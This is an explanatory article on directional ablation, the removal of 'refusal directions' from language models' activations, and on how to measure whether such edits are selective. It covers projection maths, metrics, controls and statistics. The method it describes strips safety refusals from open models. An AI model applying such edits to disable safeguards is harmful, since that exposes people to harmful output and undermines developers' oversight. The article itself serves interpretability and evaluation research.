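# Removing refusal directions from language models: how to measure whether the effect is selective

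## Projecting a behaviour out of a language model

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals usually open with a stock apology. Since 2024, researchers have found that they can remove much of this behaviour from open models by deleting one direction, or a handful, from the numbers that pass through the model while it runs. This is called projection or directional ablation. Several papers call it surgical, meaning that it changes only refusal. Whether that is true depends on how the deletion affects the model's responses to prompts it was not meant to change.

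### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can use whatever earlier layers have added, unless a layer in between deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

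An activation is the value of this vector at one token and one layer. A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space, and the dot product v·h is the component of an activation h along it. Researchers interpret this component as the amount of some property in the activation. This interpretation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that models encode high-level concepts as directions. When one direction does not capture a property, researchers use a subspace, which contains every linear combination of a small set of directions.

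Even before any experiment, there is reason to expect that deleting one direction from the residual stream will affect other signals. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So many signals cannot all have perpendicular directions. Some must overlap, and deleting one direction also removes a little of the signals that overlap with it.

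### The projection and a worked example

To remove a single direction, subtract the component along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

For a subspace, put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. If the columns are orthonormal (each of length 1, all perpendicular to one another), the formula is

h′ = h − VVᵀh

The result has no component along any column of V, so applying the projection again changes nothing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) apply the one-direction form at every layer and token position, so no layer receives the direction as input.

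A three-dimensional example is enough to show what happens. It uses v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and two activations, one from a harmful prompt and one from a benign prompt.

| Activation | Component along v | After projection | Distance moved, as a share of the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: (5, 0, 2) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4, 2) | 56% |
| Benign: (1, 0, 6) | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48, 6) | 10% |

Both activations now have a component of zero along v, but the edit has also changed their second coordinate, which was zero in both cases and is now −2.4 in one and −0.48 in the other. If a later layer uses that coordinate for something unrelated, such as the formality of the reply, the edit has changed that too.

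The subspace formula h − VVᵀh gives the wrong result when the directions are correlated. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose dot product is 0.6, applying the formula to the harmful activation gives (−1.8, −2.4, 2). The formula subtracts the shared part twice, so the component along v₂ changes from +3 to −3 instead of becoming zero. An experiment that uses the formula without correcting for this doesn't measure the effect of removing the directions. Subtracting from v₂ its component along v₁ and rescaling the remainder to unit length gives (0, 1, 0). Projecting out v₁ and this new vector gives the correct result, (0, 0, 2). Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, get the same effect with a pseudoinverse, a matrix that corrects for the overlaps in one step.

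### Does projection limit itself?

The worked example suggests that the edit may not need a separate way to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Projection subtracts exactly as much of v as an activation contains, so it changes a prompt's activations only slightly when they contain little of v.

The arithmetic is right, but the projection still changed the benign activation. The activation would have stayed the same only if its component along the direction had been exactly zero, and the usual way of finding a direction doesn't ensure this for benign prompts. A method that looks for the difference between two groups returns the same direction whether their components average 3 and 0.6 or 10 and 7.6, because the difference is 2.4 in both cases.

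Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) made this objection more generally in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. Setting a component to zero assumes that the behaviour is absent at zero, but typical activations lie far from the origin and most behaviours have a typical level other than none. In a recurrent RWKV-family model, plain ablation produced gibberish. Their correction sets the component to a reference value c, the average over benign examples, so that h′ = h − (v·h − c)v. With c = 0.6, the benign activation above would not move. A benign prompt's activation with a component of 1.5 would still move by 0.9, because the correction preserves only activations whose component equals the benign average.

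*Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) provides the most direct measurement, made at the last layer, where the effect on the output could be calculated exactly. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between activation and refusal direction averaged 0.32 for harmful prompts and −0.28 for benign ones. The cosine determines what share of its length an activation loses, so the edit disturbed a typical benign prompt nearly as much as a typical harmful one, in the opposite direction. It changed 44% of the model's answers to ordinary requests so much that their string similarity to the originals fell below one half, though a judge model comparing old and new answers mostly found no large net loss in quality. The edit disturbed benign prompts because last-layer activations cluster around a shared direction far from the origin, and the refusal direction overlapped with it. The overlap was small in four of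 the eight models, where the self-limiting argument holds up better. Dang and Ngo make no claim about middle layers, where most refusal experiments intervene.

Averages also don't show how strongly the most extreme benign prompts project onto a refusal direction. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) projected 10,000 benign prompts onto one and found the 99th percentile at 3.44 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. Requests that the model refused were at 6.3 to 8.3 on the same scale, so one benign prompt in a hundred projects at least roughly half as far as a refused one.

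Researchers who want to leave benign activations unchanged usually build a safeguard into the method. *AlphaSteer* (2025) restricts its edit to the null space of a sample of benign activations to make the edit zero on them, though it still describes them as only nearly unaffected. Conditional steering, in the version that *SteeringSafety* (2025) tests, intervenes only when an activation's cosine similarity with a chosen vector passes a threshold. Plain projection has neither safeguard. Outside refusal, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a case where projection at a single layer wiped out both the target class and the classes it was supposed to preserve.

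A small displacement may or may not do damage, because later layers are nonlinear. It may leave the text unchanged, or it may switch the model between two almost equally likely opening words and so change the rest of the text. The self-limiting argument concerns only distances in activation space, so checking whether it holds for behaviour requires examining the outputs.

### How researchers find the directions

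The simplest way to find a refusal direction is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other. They did this for every layer and for several token positions after the instruction, then used separate validation prompts to pick one vector, partly based on how little it changed other behaviour. In an earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the same researchers made no claim about what the vector represents and said it might encode "harm" or "danger". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such a direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts, rather than a general axis of refusal.

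A second way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier to tell two groups of activations apart and use its weight vector. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that such a direction is rarely the only one. After it is projected out, a new classifier can often still recover the property better than chance. Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the training and projection until a new classifier learns nothing, removing another dimension each time. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 such rounds with a single projection along the difference of means for removing gender information from word representations. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and left the neighbourhoods of randomly chosen words more stable, but the iterative method scored better on one standard test of biased associations.

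Principal component analysis can find a direction from paired contrasts. *Representation Engineering* (2023) takes between 5 and 128 pairs of prompts, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, normalises the differences and keeps the direction along which they vary most. A principal component has no natural sign, so the labels have to determine which end means "more". Keeping further components gives a subspace. Wang and colleagues note that standard principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of the differences, whereas singular value decomposition does not. If every pair differs in the same way, that common difference is the mean, so centring removes it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) avoids this loss by keeping the mean difference between refusing and compliant responses as the first of four orthonormal directions, then looking for the other three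 in what is left of the paired differences.

Researchers can also find directions without starting from a contrast, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token and is usually zero. Researchers then look for the features that go with refusal. *EmoRSS* (2026) selects the 32 features whose directions align best with a reference vector and, since these directions are not perpendicular, orthonormalises them before projecting. Setting a feature's strength to zero changes only the tokens where that feature is active, whereas projecting out its direction removes everything along that direction, whichever features contributed to it.

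### Removing a direction and adding one

The opposite intervention adds the same multiple of the direction to every activation, h′ = h + αv. With α = 2 in the worked example, the harmful prompt's component along v rises from 3 to 5 and the benign prompt's from 0.6 to 2.6. The gap stays at 2.4, so a later layer could still distinguish the two prompts along v. Projection removes this gap by setting both components to zero.

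Wang and colleagues add a direction to test whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and treat removal as evidence that the behaviour depends on it. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other, and addition is the easier test to pass. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding a direction for harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding a separate direction for refusal itself brought the figure to 100%. A refusal after addition therefore does not show whether the direction represents harmfulness or refusal. After removal, refusals may stop because the model has lost something that refusing requires, such as the ability to write coherent text, so Wang and colleagues count an ablation as successful only when the response stays coherent.

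### Refusal, over-refusal and the prompt sets

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, distinguish harmful-refusal, where a model correctly declines a dangerous request, from over-refusal, where it declines a safe request that resembles a dangerous one. A typical trigger for over-refusal is a request to translate a sentence with violent wording. Although the two kinds of refusal look alike as text, their internal representations are less similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.41 between the average directions for over-refusal and harmful-refusal at one middle layer. Removing the harmful-refusal direction should therefore only partly weaken over-refusal.

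Experiments need three kinds of prompts. Most take their harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench. Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, which comes with a classifier for judging the answers. JailbreakBench has 100 instructions in ten categories, including disinformation and privacy. Plainly benign requests nearly always come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions from Stanford.

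Borderline requests are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest pairs safe prompts like this with unsafe counterparts. OR-Bench has 80,000 synthetic prompts for testing over-refusal, and PHTest is another machine-generated set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The choice of harmless prompts affects both the refusal direction and the assessment of whether removing it is selective. AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as harmfulness, and a difference of means captures all of these differences. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fits its refusal direction on harmful prompts against Alpaca, but trains its detector of harmful requests against benign prompts with alarming wording, so that vocabulary is less useful for telling the two classes apart. A side-effect test that uses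 only Alpaca can miss effects on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because Alpaca prompts are the least likely to share other features with the harmful set.

### What "surgical" claims

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their method "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". *Surgical Refusal Ablation* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that its method causes much less drift in the model's output distribution than standard ablation and preserves performance on mathematics and code, as judged by a perplexity proxy (how well the edited model predicts such text). This claim is relative to a cruder edit, so it could be entirely true even if benign answers still changed.

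Calling an edit "surgical" implies that the model refuses fewer harmful prompts, answers benign prompts as before, and keeps skills unrelated to refusal. These claims can fail independently, and a low refusal rate after the edit supports only the first. The right outcome for borderline prompts depends on the aim of the edit. Fewer over-refusals are part of the intended effect if the aim was to remove all refusal, but they are a side effect, even if a welcome one, if the aim was to change only the response to harmful requests. Experimenters have to state the aim before running the test, because otherwise they could describe almost any XSTest result as selective.

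## How selectivity is scored

Once experimenters have stated the aim of an edit, they have to choose what to measure. The obvious measure is the number of refusals before and after the edit, which is easy to interpret but changes only when the model switches between refusing and answering a prompt. A continuous score also reflects smaller changes, and researchers often summarise such scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

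### Counting pairs

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well a score separates two groups. To draw it for harmful and benign prompts, lower a threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and, at each height, plot the share of harmful prompts above it against the share of benign prompts above it. The same area comes out without a curve if you compare every harmful prompt with every benign one and count the pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. A tie counts as half a pair. For m harmful and n benign prompts,

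AUC = (pairs where the harmful prompt scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

An AUC of 1 means every harmful prompt scores above every benign one. A score unrelated to harmfulness gives about 0.5, and a value near 0 means benign prompts score higher.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all of them or converting log-odds into probabilities doesn't change it. This makes it easier to compare models whose scores have different ranges, but it also means the AUC can't be used to tell which scores lie above the level at which the model refuses.

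The worked example below uses the refusal score of Arditi and colleagues. P is the total probability the model gives to the few tokens that usually begin its refusals. The score is the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 0.5, about 3 when P is 0.95 and about −3 when P is 0.05. The example assumes that the model refuses exactly when the score is above 0, which is only roughly true of real models.

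### Probe AUC, refusal-score AUC and effect AUC

Papers can report three different quantities under the name AUC.

A probe AUC measures how well a classifier trained on the model's activations separates two kinds of prompt. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained such classifiers on 200 harmful and 200 borderline prompts and got an AUC of 0.858 at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A high AUC shows that a linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart from that layer's activations. Because the measurement doesn't involve editing the model, it can't show whether the model uses this distinction when it refuses, or what would happen if someone removed it.

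A refusal-score AUC comes from the model's own output. It measures how well the model's inclination to refuse separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so computing it again after an edit shows how much of that separation is left. It doesn't measure how many prompts the model refuses. The choice of test prompts can also fix the starting value. Arditi and colleagues drop harmful prompts with refusal log-odds below 0 and harmless prompts with refusal log-odds above 0, so every model starts with an AUC of 1 on their filtered data.

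An effect AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one harmful and one benign prompt, in which the edit lowered the harmful prompt's score more. Of the three quantities, it is the only one that directly compares the edit's effect on harmful prompts with its effect on benign ones, but it doesn't show that either effect is large.

### Three edits to the same eight prompts

Suppose a model's refusal log-odds before any edit are 4, 3, 2 and 1 on four harmful prompts and −3, −4, −5 and −6 on four benign ones. The model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the benign ones, and the refusal-score AUC is 16/16.

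| Edit | Harmful scores fall by | Benign scores fall by | Refusal-score AUC after | Effect AUC | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Selective | 5 | 0.1 | 15/16 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Negligible | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The uniform edit stops every refusal, but its refusal-score AUC stays at 1 because the edit preserves the order of the scores. An unchanged AUC therefore doesn't show that behaviour is unchanged. All 16 pairs tie on the size of the change, so the effect AUC is 0.5.

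After the selective edit, the harmful scores are −1, −2, −3 and −4 and the benign scores are −3.1, −4.1, −5.1 and −6.1. Only one pair is out of order, the harmful prompt at −4 and the benign one at −3.1, so the refusal-score AUC hardly changes, even though the edit affected the harmful prompts fifty times as much as the benign ones. If the edit lowered the harmful scores by 10 instead of 5, the refusal-score AUC would drop to 1/16, but the refusal counts and the effect AUC would stay as they are in the table.

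The negligible edit changes no decisions, but it has the same effect AUC as the selective edit because a fall of 0.2 is larger than a fall of 0.1 in every pair. An effect AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the typical size of the change in each group and the refusal rates before and after the edit.

The effect AUC also depends on the scale of the score, unlike the other two measures. The uniform edit lowers the log-odds of refusing by the same amount for every prompt, which gives an effect AUC of 0.5. On the probability scale, the same edit lowers the harmful prompt with log-odds of 4 from 0.98 to 0.27, a fall of 0.71, and the benign prompt with log-odds of −3 from 0.047 to 0.0003, a fall of less than 0.05. The benign prompts fall less because their probabilities were already close to zero. The harmful prompt now has the larger fall in all 16 pairs, so the effect AUC is 1. Both values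 are correct, so a paper that reports an effect AUC has to state the scale.

The effect AUC is not an established statistic in work on steering. *SARSteer* (2025), which steers audio-language models towards refusing harmful requests, uses a similar measure. For each prompt, it averages the dot product between the steering vector and the activation over layers, as a proxy for how strongly the vector acts on that prompt. The mean was higher for 100 harmful queries than for 100 safe ones (p = 0.001), with a standardised difference of 0.47. The paper cites this as support for its claim that the signal is active on harmful queries and suppressed on safe ones. But if both groups followed normal distributions, a difference of 0.47 would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.63, so the safe query would have the higher value in more than a third of harmful-safe pairs. This conversion is rough because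 the harmful group had a long upper tail, but a small p-value is compatible with a lot of overlap between the groups.

### Refusal rates and floor effects

The simplest behavioural measures are the changes in the refusal rate on harmful, plainly benign and borderline prompts. To get a single number, researchers can subtract the benign change from the harmful change:

(harmful rate before − harmful rate after) − (benign rate before − benign rate after)

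The uniform edit scores (100% − 0%) − (0% − 0%), or 100 points, the most an edit can score without making the model refuse more benign prompts. The selective edit also scores 100 points. The measure can't distinguish the two edits because of a floor effect, since the model refused no benign prompts to begin with and a rate of zero can't fall. Arditi and colleagues deliberately create this effect by dropping the harmless prompts that the model already seems likely to refuse, so the benign refusal rate starts at or near zero.

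Borderline prompts help because models often refuse some of them. Suppose we add a borderline prompt with a score of 2 to the example. The uniform edit lowers the score to −3, and the model answers. The selective edit lowers it to 1.9, and the model still refuses. Adding this one prompt is enough to reveal the difference between the edits, because it starts above the threshold while the other four start far below it.

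Evaluators can also choose a test set on which both rates can rise or fall. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses a balanced set on which the refusal rate for harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate for benign ones both start at 50%. It adds directions to increase refusal and measures selectivity as the gap between the two rates. At high strength, both rates approached their ceiling and different directions looked nearly identical, though their curves were still distinguishable at moderate strength. A selectivity figure taken at one strength may therefore reflect a floor or ceiling more than the direction itself.

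Researchers sometimes tune an edit to maximise this kind of gap. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), which aims to reduce over-refusal and scores three kinds of specificity separately, uses a validation set to pick the steering strength that maximises compliance on borderline prompts minus compliance on harmful ones. A gap reported on the prompts used for tuning would be too favourable, because the experimenter chose the strength that made it large.

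### Changes in benign answers

A model can answer the same benign prompts as before and still answer them differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this at the level of single tokens. Let P(t) be the probability of token t before the edit and Q(t) the probability after it. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens in the model's vocabulary. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows when the edit takes probability away from tokens that the original model favoured. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, so the order needs stating.

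Here are two benign prompts on which the model has only two possible first words.

| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | KL divergence | Most likely first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.116 | Same |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.0008 | Different |

Using natural logarithms, the divergence in the first row is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116, more than a hundred times that in the second row. Yet a model that always picks the most likely token would begin its answer with the same word as before in the first row and a different word in the second, where the rest of the answer could change too. KL divergence is a good measure of how far the distribution moved, but researchers still have to compare the generated answers.

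Arditi and colleagues use KL divergence when they select a direction. They average it over 32 harmless validation prompts, at the position just before the response begins, and reject any candidate with an average of 0.1 or more. The directions they chose for their 13 models had averages between 0.014 and 0.092. The selection rule guaranteed values below 0.1 on those prompts, so these figures are not independent evidence of a small side effect. An average over 32 prompts can also hide a severe change on one of them. If 31 had a divergence of 0 and the last had 2.5, the average would be 0.078 and the direction would pass. A high percentile over fresh prompts would reveal such a case. Measuring at later tokens also matters, because an edit can leave the first word unchanged and alter what follows.

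Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. A rise in average loss from 2.00 to 2.05 raises perplexity from 7.39 to 7.77, or about 5%. Arditi and colleagues measure the loss on standard text collections and on text the model itself generated. Ordinary text contains few passages related to refusal, so the average loss can stay flat while answers to borderline prompts change.

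Edits made through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need a different baseline, because replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction loses some information even when no feature is edited. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this replacement as the change in language-model loss, which varied considerably between layers in Qwen3-1.7B. To isolate the effect of removing a refusal feature, an experimenter should compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

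Task accuracy, the share of benchmark questions a model answers correctly, is the most familiar measure of side effects and one of the coarsest. If an edit makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change even though ten answers did. Counting the changes in each direction reveals them. Arditi and colleagues check whether accuracy after the edit lies within a 99% confidence interval around the original accuracy. This test is easier to pass on a small benchmark because the interval is wider.

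All these measures depend on how a paper handles broken output. Before computing the refusal score, *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which steers SAE features to increase refusal, removes responses that steering has broken. This keeps gibberish from counting as a change in refusal, but it also removes the worst side effects from the data. A paper that filters this way should report how many responses it removed.

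### Controls

Deleting any direction disturbs a model a little, and that alone may make it stop refusing. The usual check is to repeat the edit with random directions. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), deleting random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.45 in the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, but did not reduce refusal in the larger ones.

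The random subspace should have the same rank (number of dimensions) as the subspace under test. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), deleting 256 random directions from a 768-channel layer of the small model Pythia-160M reduced performance on a bracket-matching task by 42%. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced performance by only 2% on a parity task, which asks whether a count is odd or even. A deletion that barely affects one task can badly damage another, so experimenters need to run the control on every outcome they report, including benign answers.

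Random-direction controls also need several draws. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along random directions and found no clear systematic change in how often it declined to answer, but relied on a single generation run. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages its control over five random subspaces of equal rank. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives the range of effects over ten random directions, so readers can check whether the refusal direction's effect falls outside it. The paper measures the gap between how often a model says it intended its own responses and how often it says it intended responses that an attacker had begun for it. In four models, deleting the refusal direction narrowed this gap more than any of the random directions did, but in Qwen3-14B, a random direction narrowed it by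 a comparable amount.

The individual rates differed even where the gaps between them matched. With the refusal direction deleted, the two rates converged at about 74%. With a random direction deleted, one stayed near 85% and the other rose to 88%. Two edits can produce the same difference between groups by changing the groups in different ways, which is a reason to report both rates as well as the difference.

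A control may also have a substantial effect of its own. An example from outside refusal research is *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), which studies how models choose between alternative facts. In that study, a difference-of-means direction and the random control both succeeded at a rate of 0.583. A direction learned by optimisation reached 0.883, and the evidence for it is the margin of 0.3 over the control.

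A random subspace of the same rank can be too weak a control for a refusal subspace, because deleting it may remove much less of each activation. A random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of an activation's squared length, which is less than 0.1% for 4 dimensions out of 5,120. A refusal subspace may contain far more, because researchers look for directions along which activations differ strongly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compares 26 SAE features linked to a model correcting itself with random features that are active about as often and about as strongly. Deleting the self-correction features reduced self-correction, but deleting any of three matched random sets did not.

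Another way to get a comparable disturbance is to delete a subspace that carries an unrelated concept, such as writing style. It helps if both subspaces come from the same procedure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) built subspaces for a speaker's persona, for style and for topic from 12 pairs of descriptions each, so that none had the advantage of more varied data. Nadaf tested how far the style and topic subspaces overlapped with the persona subspace. Deleting them as well would show whether the behaviour survives the loss of another meaningful subspace.

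Chen and colleagues ran both random and benign controls, although their method changes training rather than activations. They fine-tune a model to answer borderline prompts. The gradients from those prompts are the directions in which training moves the model's weights, and the method removes the part of them that lies in a subspace obtained from harmful prompts. The controls instead remove the part in a random subspace or in one obtained from benign prompts, both of the same rank. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat then complied with borderline prompts, so higher figures mean less over-refusal.

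| Subspace removed during training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 66.0% | 91.0% |
| Random | 84.9% | 59.7% | 86.8% |
| Benign | 79.6% | 51.2% | 78.6% |
| Harmful | 92.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% |

Removing the harmful subspace worked best on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard and made little difference on PHTest. Removing the benign control subspace did the most damage, which supports the claim that the choice of subspace matters. The result for the random control is harder to explain. A random subspace of about ten dimensions should contain almost none of a gradient with over a million components, so removing that subspace should change almost nothing. Yet compliance on XSTest fell by 5 points, while the standard deviation between ordinary training runs was 0.7 points. The comparison covers only borderline prompts, so it doesn't show how the controls affected refusals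 of harmful prompts.

Deleting random or unrelated subspaces as a control tests whether the effect depends on deleting this particular subspace, but not whether the subspace contains only the intended property. In Nadaf's experiments, for example, 27.7% of a model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. Deleting the persona subspace throughout training reduced this to 0%, while deleting a random subspace of equal rank had no effect. But deleting the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to produce.

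*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) has a control for this second problem. The paper removed a property such as part of speech from a language model's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. One control removes the same number of random directions. The other restores the correct value of the missing property and trains the later part of the model to use it. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the deletion probably removed other information too. A version for refusal could tell the edited model whether each prompt is harmful and test whether both its refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts return. Recovery would not be conclusive, because the extra training might teach the model to compensate for unrelated damage.

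### Sampling error

Every figure so far comes from a limited sample of prompts. For an AUC, the usual approximation is the one that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. With A for the AUC and m harmful and n benign prompts, the squared standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.75 with 100 prompts per group, Q₁ is 0.6, Q₂ is about 0.643 and the standard error is about 0.034. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.82. Results of 0.75 and 0.80 from separate samples of this size are therefore compatible with no difference at all.

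The formula can also be used to check published intervals. Chen and colleagues reported a probe AUC of 0.858 with an interval of 0.837 to 0.871, which they computed by bootstrap resampling (recomputing the statistic on many samples drawn from the original prompts). For 200 prompts per group, the formula gives about 0.82 to 0.90, which is more than twice as wide, so the published interval may understate the uncertainty.

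For a refusal rate p measured on n prompts, Arditi and colleagues calculate the standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n). A rate of 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The formula is unreliable at the rates that matter most here, because it gives an error of zero when the model refuses nothing. A better method is to calculate the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 prompts, which is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ for a true refusal rate r and equals 5% when r is 2.95%. Zero refusals in 100 prompts are therefore compatible with a true rate near 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts with no refusals. The same limit applies when a paper reports that an edit caused no new refusals of benign prompts.

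Comparing the same prompts before and after an edit reduces the standard error of the measured change. Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 borderline prompts before the edit and 10 after it, because it stops refusing ten prompts and starts refusing none. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a standard error of 5 percentage points for the difference, while pairing them by prompt gives 3. Chen and colleagues use this pairing to compare training methods, and their bootstrap resamples training runs as well as prompts.

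Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so Nadaf treats the prompt, not the single answer, as the unit for statistical tests. Generating ten answers to each of 100 prompts improves the estimate for those prompts, but it doesn't show how the model responds to kinds of request they leave out.

A change can also be statistically reliable but too small to matter. *Look Before You Steer* counts a feature as effective only if it shifts the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. This threshold is partly arbitrary, but the paper bases it on pilot runs in which rewording the prompts alone moved the rate by 3 to 4 points. Side effects also need a threshold, set before the experiment, because failing to detect a change in a small sample isn't evidence that the change is small.

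### A minimal report

| Figure to report | Prompts or text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rates before and after the edit, with counts | Harmful, plainly benign and borderline, each separately | Shows the change in behaviour and any floor or ceiling |
| Refusal-score AUC before and after | Harmful against benign, then harmful against borderline | Shows whether the model's scores still separate the groups |
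| Effect AUC, with the scale and the median change in each group | Same comparisons | Shows which group the edit affected more, and by how much |
| KL divergence: average, high percentile and token positions | Benign prompts not used to choose the edit | Detects changes in answers that the model still gives |
| Perplexity, and the number of task answers that changed in each direction | Ordinary text and unrelated tasks | Detects damage to other abilities |
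| Number of incoherent or discarded responses | All prompts | Keeps broken output from disappearing from the results |
| All the figures above for several random subspaces of equal rank and at least one unrelated concept | Same prompts and text | Separates the effect of this subspace from general disturbance |
| Confidence intervals based on paired prompts, and the smallest change that would matter | All comparisons | Shows how large an undetected side effect could be |

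## Experiments that remove a single direction

Most later work on removing refusal builds on an experiment by Arditi and colleagues. They removed one direction, chosen separately for each model, from 13 open chat models in five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all harmful requests before the edit and far fewer after it. The experiment did not establish how selective the removal was, and later studies have tested this on borderline prompts, other kinds of refusal and models that reason before answering.

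### Choosing one direction from many

The difference of means gives one candidate direction for every combination of layer and token position. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five positions after the instruction, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts and calculated three numbers:

- the average refusal score on the harmful prompts after removing the candidate
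- the average refusal score on the harmless prompts after adding it
- the average KL divergence on the harmless prompts after removing it

They chose the candidate with the lowest first number, provided that the second was above 0 and the third below 0.1. The second condition ensures that adding the direction makes the model lean towards refusing harmless requests. The researchers also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the opening words of a refusal. When they asked the edited Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, it did, so the model could still produce that wording after the edit.

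The refusal score in this selection step comes from the probabilities of opening words, but the main results come from full answers to 100 JailbreakBench instructions. The researchers checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, to judge whether it was safe. In Llama-3 8B, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, while the share judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the edited model's answers therefore contained no refusal phrase but were still judged safe. In a similar case, the edited Llama-3 70B corrected a false claim that the prompt had asked it to support. Counting only refusal phrases would therefore overstate the change in behaviour.

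The size of the effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B complied with an average of 30% of HarmBench requests, with a standard deviation of 23 points. For the edited Qwen 7B, the average was 77% and the standard deviation was 6 points. A single figure for how much refusal an edit removes can therefore be misleading, and side effects measured under one system prompt may differ under another.

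In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the model answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the model began refusing them. Together, the two tests support the claim that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal. But neither test measures how removing the direction changes responses to borderline prompts, where a loss of selectivity would be easiest to see.

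### Why the KL filter weakens the later evidence

The 0.1 limit guaranteed that candidates passing the filter had low KL values on the validation prompts, but it also makes those values too low on average. Suppose a candidate's true average over all harmless prompts is 0.11, and an average over 32 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are roughly normal, about 31 of 100 such candidates would measure below 0.1 and pass the filter, even though their true averages are all above the limit.

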